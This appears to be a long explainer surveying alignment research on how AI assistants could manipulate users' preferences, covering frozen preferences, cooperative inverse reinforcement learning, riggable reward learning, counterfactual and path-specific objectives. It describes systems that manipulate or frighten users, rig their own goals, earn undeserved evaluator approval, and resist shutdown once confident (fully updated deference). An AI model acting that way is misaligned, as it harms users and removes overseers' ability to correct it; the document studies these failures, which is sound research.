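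Rereading the preferences at each step limits this damage. Carroll and colleagues show that a system which replans this way, always scoring the future by the person's present state, behaves essentially like the TI-ignoring agent. It makes Derek a poet and stops pushing once he hates it. But it still leads him into a life he will regret, because when choosing, it ignores how he will feel about that life. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward, perhaps in this replanning form, to Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which a person acts rationally by pursuing his present aims without giving special weight to his future ones.

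### Freezing values but not beliefs

Frozen preferences also can't reflect what the person learns later. In the clickbait example, initial reward scores every headline by the preferences the reader had when she still trusted the site. The system therefore shows her clickbait indefinitely and disregards her disappointment, which was the most useful feedback it could have had.

Another option is to freeze only Alice's values and let her beliefs improve. The assistant would then judge a meal by what Alice cared about in May and what anyone has since learned about food. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective of roughly this kind, which scores each step as the person would score it if her beliefs were correct. This would also remove the reward for deceiving her, since giving her a false belief would no longer raise the score.

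The difficulty is that θ combines Alice's values and beliefs, and her ratings aren't enough to separate them. Suppose she starts with 9 points for a burger's taste, then subtracts the weight she puts on her health times the harm she thinks the burger does. In May she gives the burger 3 and a salad 4, so she wants the salad. The 6 points she subtracted could come from a weight of 2 and a believed harm of 3, or from a weight of 1 and a believed harm of 6. Later research puts the true harm at 4.

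| May Alice's health weight | Harm she believed in | Burger in May | Burger with the true harm | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Salad |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Burger |

Both versions of Alice gave the same ratings in May, but under their frozen values they should now get different dinners. The assistant could have asked her how harmful she thought burgers were, which would probably be enough for such a simple question. In general, developers would need a model of how people's mistakes affect what they say and choose. The usual model assumes that people know all the relevant facts and pick better options more often, so under it a weak chess player can appear to be trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behavior, and they doubt that anyone has a scalable way to approximate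 this.

Sometimes it isn't clear how to separate new information from a change in values. Derek may have discovered what a poet's days are like, or his tastes may have changed once he was living them, and he might not know which. His old values, combined with better information, might have supported the assistant leaving him alone if he made a discovery, but would have supported it going ahead if his tastes changed.

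Frozen values also have to cover situations the person never considered. Alice's view of "unhealthy food" in May might give little guidance about a drug that makes burgers harmless. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a related problem for an AI system's own desires. Limiting how those desires update can help stop the system from exploiting flaws in its instructions, but the system then has to work out how its old concepts extend to new cases, and the result depends on the order in which it learned things.

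### Who chooses the moment

Initial reward takes θ₀ as given, but somebody has to choose the starting time. In practice this is often whoever collects the feedback, and the date may depend on a product launch. A developer who freezes people's preferences as recorded today protects them only from later influence, because the record already includes the effects of years of earlier recommender systems.

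Fixing a person's preferences at an earlier time looks very different if she chooses it herself. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she was fixing one of her own preferences. The assistant would be useless for this purpose if it gave in at her first craving.

Economists have studied such arrangements since at least the 1950s, when Robert Strotz examined why people make plans, such as saving for retirement, and then fail to keep to them. Someone who foresees this can use a commitment device, which prevents her from choosing differently later, or can consider only plans that she would actually follow. Strotz assumed that her underlying preferences stay the same and that she merely gives too much weight to the near future. That assumption fits a craving at eleven at night, but it fits much less well if Alice has changed her mind after a year of thinking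 about her health.

This kind of commitment avoids some of the faults of a general freeze. It covers only food, Alice knows that it exists, and she chose it with a particular weakness in mind. It doesn't show that her earlier self is always the better judge, since a conspiracy theorist could just as sincerely tell his assistant to ignore him if he ever starts to doubt. The assistant also has to work out when the rule should end, unless Alice has said so. She could have limited it to three months, allowed her doctor to cancel it, or required herself to ask on two separate mornings. A developer who freezes her preferences for her has to guess which of these she would have wanted.

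## Does it help to treat approval as evidence about preferences instead of as the goal?

The objectives discussed so far all score the assistant by Alice's verdicts and differ mainly in which verdicts count. Another proposal instead gives the assistant the goal of satisfying Alice's real preferences. The assistant doesn't know these preferences but assumes they are fixed, and it uses what she says and does only as evidence about them. A nurse who wants her patient to recover has no reason to cool the thermometer, because a false reading makes the treatment worse. Likewise, an assistant that wants to serve Alice's real preferences has no reason to distort what she says about them.

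### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a^H, a^R; w)

Here, s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are the human's and the robot's actions, and w is the human's preferences. (The paper writes θ for w, but θ already stands for the cognitive state, which can change, whereas w is fixed.) Only the human knows w. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of w, and learns more about w by watching her.

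Because the robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward, it has a reason to learn what she prefers, and she has a reason to teach it. Nobody needs to add learning or teaching to the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about w.

To teach the robot, the human may have to act differently than she would alone. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth w to her and each staple 1 − w. Suppose w is 0.51, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to act as if she were alone would conclude that w is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9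 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's choice after giving up 0.02 on her own.

The example also shows that the robot has to know whether she is teaching or just making what she likes, because the same two paperclips are evidence of different preferences in each case.

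### Why corrupted evidence is worthless

Everitt and colleagues call this kind of design *direct learning*. After the user provides some data D, such as a rating or a request, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w, s, a) × P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is the probability the system assigned to preferences w before seeing the data D. P(D | w, s, a), called the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the user's preferences were w, given the state of the world s and the system's action a. If the action makes the user say the same thing whatever she prefers, the likelihood is the same for every w, and the data don't change the system's probabilities.

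Suppose Alice mainly wants either to protect her health or to enjoy burgers, and her assistant thinks the two are equally likely. Serving her actual preference for a year is worth 10 points, and serving the other is worth nothing. Left alone, Alice asks for the food that fits her preference nine times out of ten. If the assistant soothes her first, she asks for burgers nine times out of ten, regardless of which preference she has.

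| What the assistant does | Its confidence in its best guess | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 50% | 5 |
| Asks her | 90% | 9 |
| Soothes her, then asks | 50% | 5 |

The assistant loses 4 points by soothing her because doing so destroys useful evidence. An assistant whose goal was her approval might have gained from soothing her.

In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent met the user only by chance. A direct learner that trusts her goes to her as soon as it can to learn what it is supposed to gather. If the world also contained a source the learner knew was unreliable, it would disregard that source.

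### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative about her preferences. This result requires their three assumptions about reward functions to hold for the data too. The data must affect the world only through what the system does with it, reveal nothing about how the world will develop, and make no difference to how good an outcome is.

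The cooperative game also assumes that the human has fixed preferences, knows them and acts rationally on them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) relaxes the assumption of rationality, but the human still knows the reward function.

Alice doesn't fit these assumptions well. Telling the assistant that she has given up burgers may strengthen her resolve, so her statement affects the world directly. She may not know what she prefers until she has tried a few weeks of salads. If she spends a year thinking about her health and decides to worry less, an assistant that assumes a single fixed w can't conclude that she changed her mind. It has to conclude either that she never cared much or that her latest statements are mistakes.

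Even where the assumptions hold, a system that seeks better information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about what she wants. This would normally go against her preferences, but a system that is still unsure of them might underestimate how much she would dislike it.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A system could also learn its goal in a way that lets it choose the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when this is possible. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The system tries to get a high score by whichever reward function it ends up with. Averaging over the reward functions gives

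e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

Let ξ be the system's prior over the environments it might be in. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history h_m, the expected result

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. If the system can shift this expectation by choosing a different policy, the process is *riggable*.

A stronger condition is that the reward function depends only on which environment the system is in. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment μ, such that for every R and h

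P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about μ. Direct learning has this form, because w is a fact about the world that the system can discover but can't change.

In their main example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it gets 10 points, while a child who adopts medicine gets 1. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents.

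| The child's prior | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
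| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree and how each will answer, it learns nothing by asking. When it asks its mother, it is choosing the career it knows she will name.

In the case with four equally likely combinations, the process is influenceable even though the child can't push the result in either direction on average, since both parents are equally likely to say "banker". If the process were uninfluenceable, each world would have a single goal, whichever parent the child asked. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks its mother becomes certain of banking, so the goal in this world would have to be banking. But a child who asks its father becomes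 certain of medicine, so the goal would also have to be medicine, and it can't be both.

### How an unriggable process can go wrong

An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its color. Normally it gets 1 point if its own color wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favors White, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

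Armstrong and colleagues use this example to show that an unriggable process can guarantee little. Unriggability fixes the average goal, but the agent can still change which goal goes with which circumstances. An assistant might be unable to make Alice any more likely to choose a strict diet, but still be able to arrange for her to choose it in exactly the weeks when it is easiest to provide.

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behavior. In a variant of the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", but it loses 1 point if it asks its mother, whichever goal it ends up with.

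| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a banker would count it | 9 | 10 |
| Score as a doctor would count it | 0 | 1 |
| Score by the goal the child adopts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either goal. The child asks its mother anyway, because it compares 9 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor. An assistant with a riggable process might likewise spend a month persuading Alice to want something easier, even if the month was a waste by both her old standards and her new ones.

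### The two theorems

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Averaged over all the histories that a policy might produce, the probability of each reward function is

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) P(R | η, μ)

The right-hand side doesn't contain π, so no policy can change it. An honest investigation can change the system's beliefs, but the system can't expect the change to go in a particular direction.

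One of the two main theorems of Armstrong and colleagues is a partial converse. If ρ is unriggable for ξ, there is another process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly larger set of environments, such that

P(o | ha, ξ) = P(o | ha, ξ′) and e_ρ(h) = e_ρ′(h)

and ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′. The first equation says that, after any history h and action a, both priors give the same probability to the next observation o. The second says that both processes lead to the same average reward function after every history. The same policies are therefore optimal for both.

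This is only partly reassuring. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the paper constructs ρ′ by changing the goals. If both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they disagree, it becomes half of each. These goals give the right averages, but neither parent proposed them. The chess process is also unriggable, so the theorem provides an uninfluenceable process for which swapping the rewards and losing on purpose is optimal. The facts that determine a system's goal therefore have to be ones the overseer would accept as settling what she wants, as well as ones the system can't change.

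The other theorem concerns the behavior of the child who pays to ask its mother. A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to score higher by every reward function the process could produce. Let σ be a relabeling, which replaces each of those reward functions with another while preserving weighted averages, and let π^{σ∘ρ} be the best policy for the relabeled process. Then

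ρ is riggable ⇔ for some σ, π^{σ∘ρ} sacrifices reward with certainty

A system with a riggable process may behave sensibly with its present reward functions, but there is always another set of reward functions with which the same process would lead it to accept a guaranteed loss. This never happens with an unriggable process.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function it would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed policy. A direct learner doesn't need a fixed policy, but it relies instead on its model of how the overseer's preferences produce her statements.

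### When the model of the person is wrong

A system can learn from experience how often Alice asks for a burger after it soothes her, but not how often she asks for one when she really prefers a salad, because nobody observes her true preferences, w, directly. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers therefore have to specify the likelihood of each request given w themselves. They would usually assume that people pick better options more often, but that may not hold for someone the system has tampered with, which is the case that matters here.

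Suppose the designers assume that Alice's requests match her preferences 90% of the time in all circumstances. If the assistant soothes her and she then asks for a burger, it assigns a 90% probability to her preferring burgers, even though a request made after soothing is no evidence of what she prefers. The assistant assumes that soothing doesn't affect her requests, so it has no reason to soothe her to influence them. But if it soothes her for another reason, perhaps because it learned to sound kind, it may confidently act on the wrong preference.

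The problem is worse if the assistant learns to predict how soothing Alice changes her answers but still takes each answer at face value. Suppose serving an Alice who wants burgers is worth 10 points and serving one who wants a diet is worth 6. If the assistant leaves her alone, it expects each answer half the time, for an average of 8 points. If it soothes her, it expects her to say "burger" nine times out of ten, for an average of 9.6. The process is now riggable, and the assistant is like the child choosing which parent to ask. Calling Alice's approval "evidence" removes the incentive to influence her only if the assistant accounts for how its own influence changes her answers.

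### Preferences or irrationality

Perhaps a system could learn the right model of Alice by observing her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone can't supply one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. Her behavior is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. Then:

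For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Any behavior is therefore compatible with any preferences, if the person is irrational in the right way.

Suppose Alice orders salads at noon and burgers at midnight. She might want to be healthy but have poor self-control at night. She might love burgers and order salads to impress her colleagues. She might want nothing and act from habit, or she might want to ruin her health but be very bad at pursuing that goal. An assistant that watched her forever would learn to predict every order, but her behavior would still give it no grounds for choosing between these explanations. The result also applies to what she says, because speech is a kind of behavior.

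Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
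- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these pairs needs little more than a description of her behavior. The argument is that any compatible pair contains enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include facts like that.

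We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic pair from its opposite. If (p, R) fits Alice's behavior, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the reverse of everything in R and systematically acts against what she wants. This second pair takes only slightly longer to describe. The ambiguity matters because, whatever policy a system follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

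Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. For example, nobody seriously thinks that Alice is trying to ruin her health and failing. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

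This reply works best for ordinary weaknesses such as midnight cravings. It works less well for influence, because people disagree about whether someone who came back from a retreat with new values discovered what she cares about or was manipulated by a guru. Asking her doesn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the system adopts Alice's own view of which of her choices are mistakes, it can influence that view too.

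### What the evaluator believed she saw

People's beliefs about what the AI is doing may be easier to specify than the rest of the model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. People judged it from video, and some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew that these people believed the hand was grasping the ball could still learn from their feedback, by counting it as approval of grasping instead of hovering.

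The paper assumes that a person values certain features of what happens, each with its own weight. Let λ be the actual features, ε the features she believes are present, and r her weights. Then

true value = ⟨λ, r⟩, while her feedback = ⟨ε, r⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. If the system knows ε, it can work backwards from her feedback to r, then use r to judge what really happened.

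Suppose Alice rates meals by a weighted sum of their taste and harm. The assistant serves her a fried meal with a taste of 3 and a harm of 4, but she believes it is grilled and has no harm, so she rates it 9. She gives a rating of 1 to another meal, which she believes has a taste of 1 and a harm of 1. The first rating implies a weight of 3 for taste, and the second then implies a weight of −2 for harm. The fried meal is really worth 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 1 to her, so her rating of 9 is no longer a reason to serve it.

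If Alice believed that every meal she rated was harmless, her ratings would give no evidence of how much she minds harm. Lang and Forré characterize this remaining ambiguity exactly. It disappears, for example, if her beliefs about the things she rates vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. An assistant that always hides the harm would therefore earn undeserved praise and also remove the evidence needed to discount that praise.

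Nobody has a list of all the features a person thinks in terms of, let alone her beliefs about each. Lang and Forré therefore weaken the requirement: a model can be good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity about which values the feedback reflects. They suggest adapting large AI models to build such models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

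The method corrects for false beliefs, so it could help when evaluators accept misleading arguments, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But it assumes that r stays fixed. If six months of soothing have changed Alice's weight for harm from −2 to −1, the method will accurately recover −1.

### Finding a bias by experiment

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study the narrower question of whether an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success, and gradually comes to favor those that seem to work. The system sees her choices but not the results.

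One kind of bias distorts what she perceives by a constant amount. She perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to her to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a restaurant really pleases Alice on 40% of her visits. She remembers all the good visits correctly, but remembers half of the bad ones as good, so she remembers being pleased 70% of the time. She will choose the restaurant exactly as often as an unbiased person would choose one that really pleased them 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell these two people apart better than chance from their choices, however long it observes them. In simulations, standard classifiers were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw how good each dinner really was could tell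 them apart, but when the question is what Alice really values, there may be no independent record of that.

The system can do better against confirmation bias, where the more a user believes in an option, the more she discounts its bad results. It can make an option fail repeatedly and see whether she gives up on it. An unbiased user soon gives up, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations with a favorable setup, forcing 16 failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which intervened only when the user chose the option herself, took 27 rounds but caused an unbiased user an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

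This test doesn't work for every bias. If a user with a constant bias never mistakes a failure for a success, forcing failures reveals nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. They didn't test the method on people, and they say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive in real use.

The test also works by interfering with the user's experience. A direct learner has a reason to make Alice's behavior more informative, and ruining her dinners for two weeks might do that. Biechy and colleagues say systems should never fabricate results, and tests should use volunteers, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. Those restrictions would have to come from something other than the goal of learning what Alice prefers.

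### A system with nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the overseer's preferences seems to add a further protection by giving a system a reason to let her overrule it. Suppose the system has a plan worth 10 points if it is right about what Alice, the overseer, prefers and −10 if it is wrong. Stopping is worth 0. Alice can stop the plan, and she makes the right decision nine times out of ten. If the system's confidence that it is right is *p*, then going ahead without asking her is worth 20*p* − 10, and leaving the decision to her is worth 10*p* − 1.

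| Confidence that it is right | Go ahead regardless | Let Alice decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

The system defers to Alice only while it is less than 90% sure. As it learns more, it has less left to learn from her decisions, and eventually deferring to her does more harm through her mistakes than good through her knowledge. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, raised it in response to the program of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which builds on the cooperative game. Even before it becomes this confident, a system that expects to do so may resist being switched off so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

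If a system's prior and likelihood are right, a defender of the proposal can reply that it doesn't need to defer to Alice once it has correctly learned what she prefers. She is better off if it resists only when she is about to make a mistake by her own real preferences. But if the prior or likelihood is wrong, the system can become confident in the wrong preferences as it learns, and it will treat her objections as data it has already explained. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI may be eager to ask humans what they prefer, but it is uncertain only about the color.

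The original protection against manipulation also weakens as the assistant becomes more confident about what Alice wants. In the earlier example, the assistant lost 4 points by soothing Alice because it needed her answer. If it is already 99% sure that she wants to protect her health, even an honest request for a burger leaves it 92% sure, so it would order the salad anyway. Since her answer wouldn't change its decision, it loses nothing by corrupting that answer. If frightening her about cholesterol would make her eat better, treating her answer as evidence no longer gives the assistant a reason not to frighten her.

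Overseers want to be able to correct a system whose learning has gone wrong. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires designers to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system learns directly but plans as if nobody will change its learning process. It then has no reason to prevent such a change, and its user can replace the process if it causes problems. However, she has to notice the problems first, and the system has no reason to help her find them. If she has come to share its mistake about what she wants, she will leave the process as it is.

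## Can the target be what the overseer would have wanted without the system's influence?

Developers could design an assistant to aim for what Alice would want in December if it had not influenced her. That target can develop as she does, but the assistant can't influence it. If the assistant instead aimed for what she will actually want in December, it would have an incentive to change her wants before then. Aiming for what she wanted in May would avoid this incentive, but the assistant would keep pursuing those wants after she had outgrown them.

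Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that holds a reward function. Suppose its owner gives a new agent one of these instructions, and the agent properly obeys it:

- Maximize the reward function that I put in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour.
- Maximize the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if I had never switched you on.

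The first instruction works like frozen preferences. The second is riggable, because the agent can write an easy reward function and put that in the envelope. The agent can still do this under the third, but its own note is no evidence of what the owner would have written. The third is therefore as uninfluenceable as the first, and it gives the owner another hour to change her mind.

### Choosing a default policy

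The same construction works for any learning process. Designers first pick a default policy, π_d. The system doesn't have to follow this policy, only to work out what would have happened if it had. For each environment μ that the system might be in, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_d, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

ρ is the original learning process, and P(h | π_d, μ) is the probability that the default policy π_d produces the history h. The system's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing the system does can change which reward function is assigned to which environment.

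Suppose the child who adopts whichever career a parent names would ask its mother by default, and its goal is now defined by what she would say. If she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's goal is banking even if it actually asks its father, because his answer no longer affects the goal.

### The agent that would rather not ask

Armstrong and colleagues tested this version of the child in a small grid world. The agent starts one square from its father and two from its mother. Money lies directly above it and a stethoscope directly below. Reaching the money earns 10 points if the right career is banking, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point if it is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1 points.

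A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it meets. If it meets neither, its goal is half banking and half medicine. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so its goal is always whatever she would say. The table gives the average reward each agent earns with its best policy, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent |
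|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Takes the money: 9.9 | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the mother, then obeys: 5.0 | Asks the father, then obeys: 2.45 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but banking doesn't become its goal until she says it, so it walks over to hear her answer and loses 0.4 points.

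The second case is more troubling. As long as the standard agent asks nobody, half of its goal is still banking, so it values the money at 5 points, or 4.9 after the move. If it asked either parent, its goal would become medicine, which is worth at most 1. Because it knows that either parent would say medicine, it avoids asking. An assistant built this way might avoid the subject of Alice's diet because it can predict what she would say.

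In the third case, the standard agent goes to its father because he is closer, and expects 5.2 points. The parents disagree half the time, and then it pursues the wrong career and ends up with −0.3 points.

But that career is wrong only because the researchers made asking the mother the default. If they had made asking the father the default, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 in the third case and done nothing wrong. In the first case, medicine would have been the correct career, and the standard agent would have scored −0.5 for going to its mother and then to the money. The experiment shows that a counterfactual agent sticks to the answer its default gives, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right.

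### A real dinner and a hypothetical judge

Everitt and colleagues call their version of this design a *counterfactual reward function*. They draw it as a twin diagram, which contains two copies of most things in the world. In one copy the agent acts as it really does. In the other it follows a fixed "safe" policy, which the designers chose because it should influence the user very little. As before, write ρ_t for the settings of the reward function at step *t*, and ρ̃_t for the settings it would have had by then in the second copy. The agent maximizes

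R(s₁; ρ̃₁) + R(s₂; ρ̃₂) + … + R(s_m; ρ̃_m)

The states come from the real world and the settings from the hypothetical one. If Alice's assistant worked this way, the real dinners would be judged as Alice would have judged them if the assistant had never soothed her.

In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she corrects reward functions can predict that she would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them whether or not she stands on its route.

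This design avoids one difficulty of treating approval as evidence. A direct learner needs an estimate of how likely Alice is to ask for a burger given her true preferences, which nobody can observe. A counterfactual agent only needs to predict what she would have asked for after different treatment. It can learn this from experience, as long as people respond to treatment the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. But the design doesn't correct Alice's mistakes, so if an unsoothed Alice would have given a confused account of what she wants, that account is still the target.

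Under the three assumptions about reward functions given earlier, the agent's only possible reason to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. With a person, this incentive could be gentle, since leaving Alice alone is an easy way to find out what she would want if nobody had interfered with her. It could also lead the agent to ask her a lot of questions.

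Armstrong and colleagues count Armstrong's earlier "counterfactual oracle" as a version of the same idea. This question-answering system aims for the answer that would have been correct if nobody had read it, so it gains nothing from an answer's effect on its readers.

### Letting the standard develop

Carroll and colleagues write a similar objective for people whose cognitive states change by themselves. Their *natural shifts* objective is

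U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where π_noop is the do-nothing policy. Every cognitive state that the person might have reached by step *t* without the system gets a vote on that step, in proportion to its probability.

This mostly fixes lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, and would return to his natural state if left alone. A system that optimizes for his initial preferences shows him conspiracy theories forever. Under natural shifts, the influenced Bob's preferences are used to score only the first step, because by the second step he would have recovered. The best policy shows him the theories once, for 100 points, and then leaves him alone for 10 points a step.

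The twin diagram and the natural shifts formula treat chance events differently. Suppose Alice's doctor phones in July with worrying results, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In a twin diagram, both copies of the world share such events, so the hypothetical Alice gets the call too. The natural shifts formula instead weights the call by how probable it was when the assistant started. That probability may be close to zero, in which case an assistant following the formula would discount a change of mind it did not cause.

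Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule. Their *constrained real-time* objective goes back to letting the real person score each moment as it comes, but it considers only policies π for which

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A policy is allowed only if it leaves the person exactly as likely to develop in any given way as she would be without the system. Her present verdict is then safe to use, because no allowed policy can change it.

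Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five of their examples:

| Example | Natural shifts | Constrained real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Derek, who dreams of being a poet | Make him a poet | Leave him alone |
| The reader who trusts a news site | Show her clickbait | Show her ordinary news |
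| The man who drinks too little water | Make him anxious about dehydration | Leave him alone |

Ordinary news is the do-nothing option in the fourth example, so the strict rule recommends inaction in all five examples. The natural shifts objective recommends action more often, and in three of the five examples the action it recommends is to change the person.

### Alice also buys the dinner

A system judged by what Alice would have wanted without its influence can still have a reason to influence the actual Alice, because her own choices, such as what to eat, affect the outcome being judged. The same is true of a system that serves her frozen preferences.

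Suppose that if Alice had never met the assistant, she would give 10 points to an evening with a salad and 0 to an evening with a burger. Left alone, she manages to eat the salad half the time. If the assistant frightens her about cholesterol, she eats it every time. Under natural shifts, leaving her alone is worth an average of 5 points an evening and frightening her is worth 10. The guarantee for counterfactual reward functions doesn't apply here because it doesn't cover preferences that Alice herself acts on.

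A defender can point out that the hypothetical Alice also has views about being frightened. If she would take off 6 points for it, the assistant gets only 4 and leaves her alone. The overseer's own objection to manipulation then counts again, now with her judgment intact. But this only protects her from methods she would recognize and object to strongly enough, so it doesn't protect Derek, who would welcome a push toward poetry.

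Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive itself. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part. A delicate thing is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to rank them. The system gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by way of the delicate part. To compute that, the designers replace the usual expected total with

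U(take action *a*, while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action *ā*)

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for 1 point. The short path is worth 10 points, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. A second agent's designers have declared the person's position delicate, so this agent values the short path as if the person were still standing there. That makes the short path worth nothing, and the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

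In Alice's case, suppose the designers count her fears and preferences as delicate. The assistant then estimates the effect of frightening her by imagining an unfrightened Alice, both to predict what she buys and to judge the result. This imagined Alice still eats burgers half the time, so frightening the real Alice is worth 5 points, the same as leaving her alone, and the assistant has no reason to do it.

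The assistant gets no credit for good influence either. If it shows Alice her test results and she starts choosing salads because of them, the improvement doesn't count, because it also comes from a change in her mind. A tutor trained this way would have no incentive to explain anything, because its results would be scored as if the pupil had learned nothing. Designers could treat only part of a person's mind as delicate, perhaps her values but not her knowledge. They would then have to separate the two, and the system could still influence her values through her knowledge.

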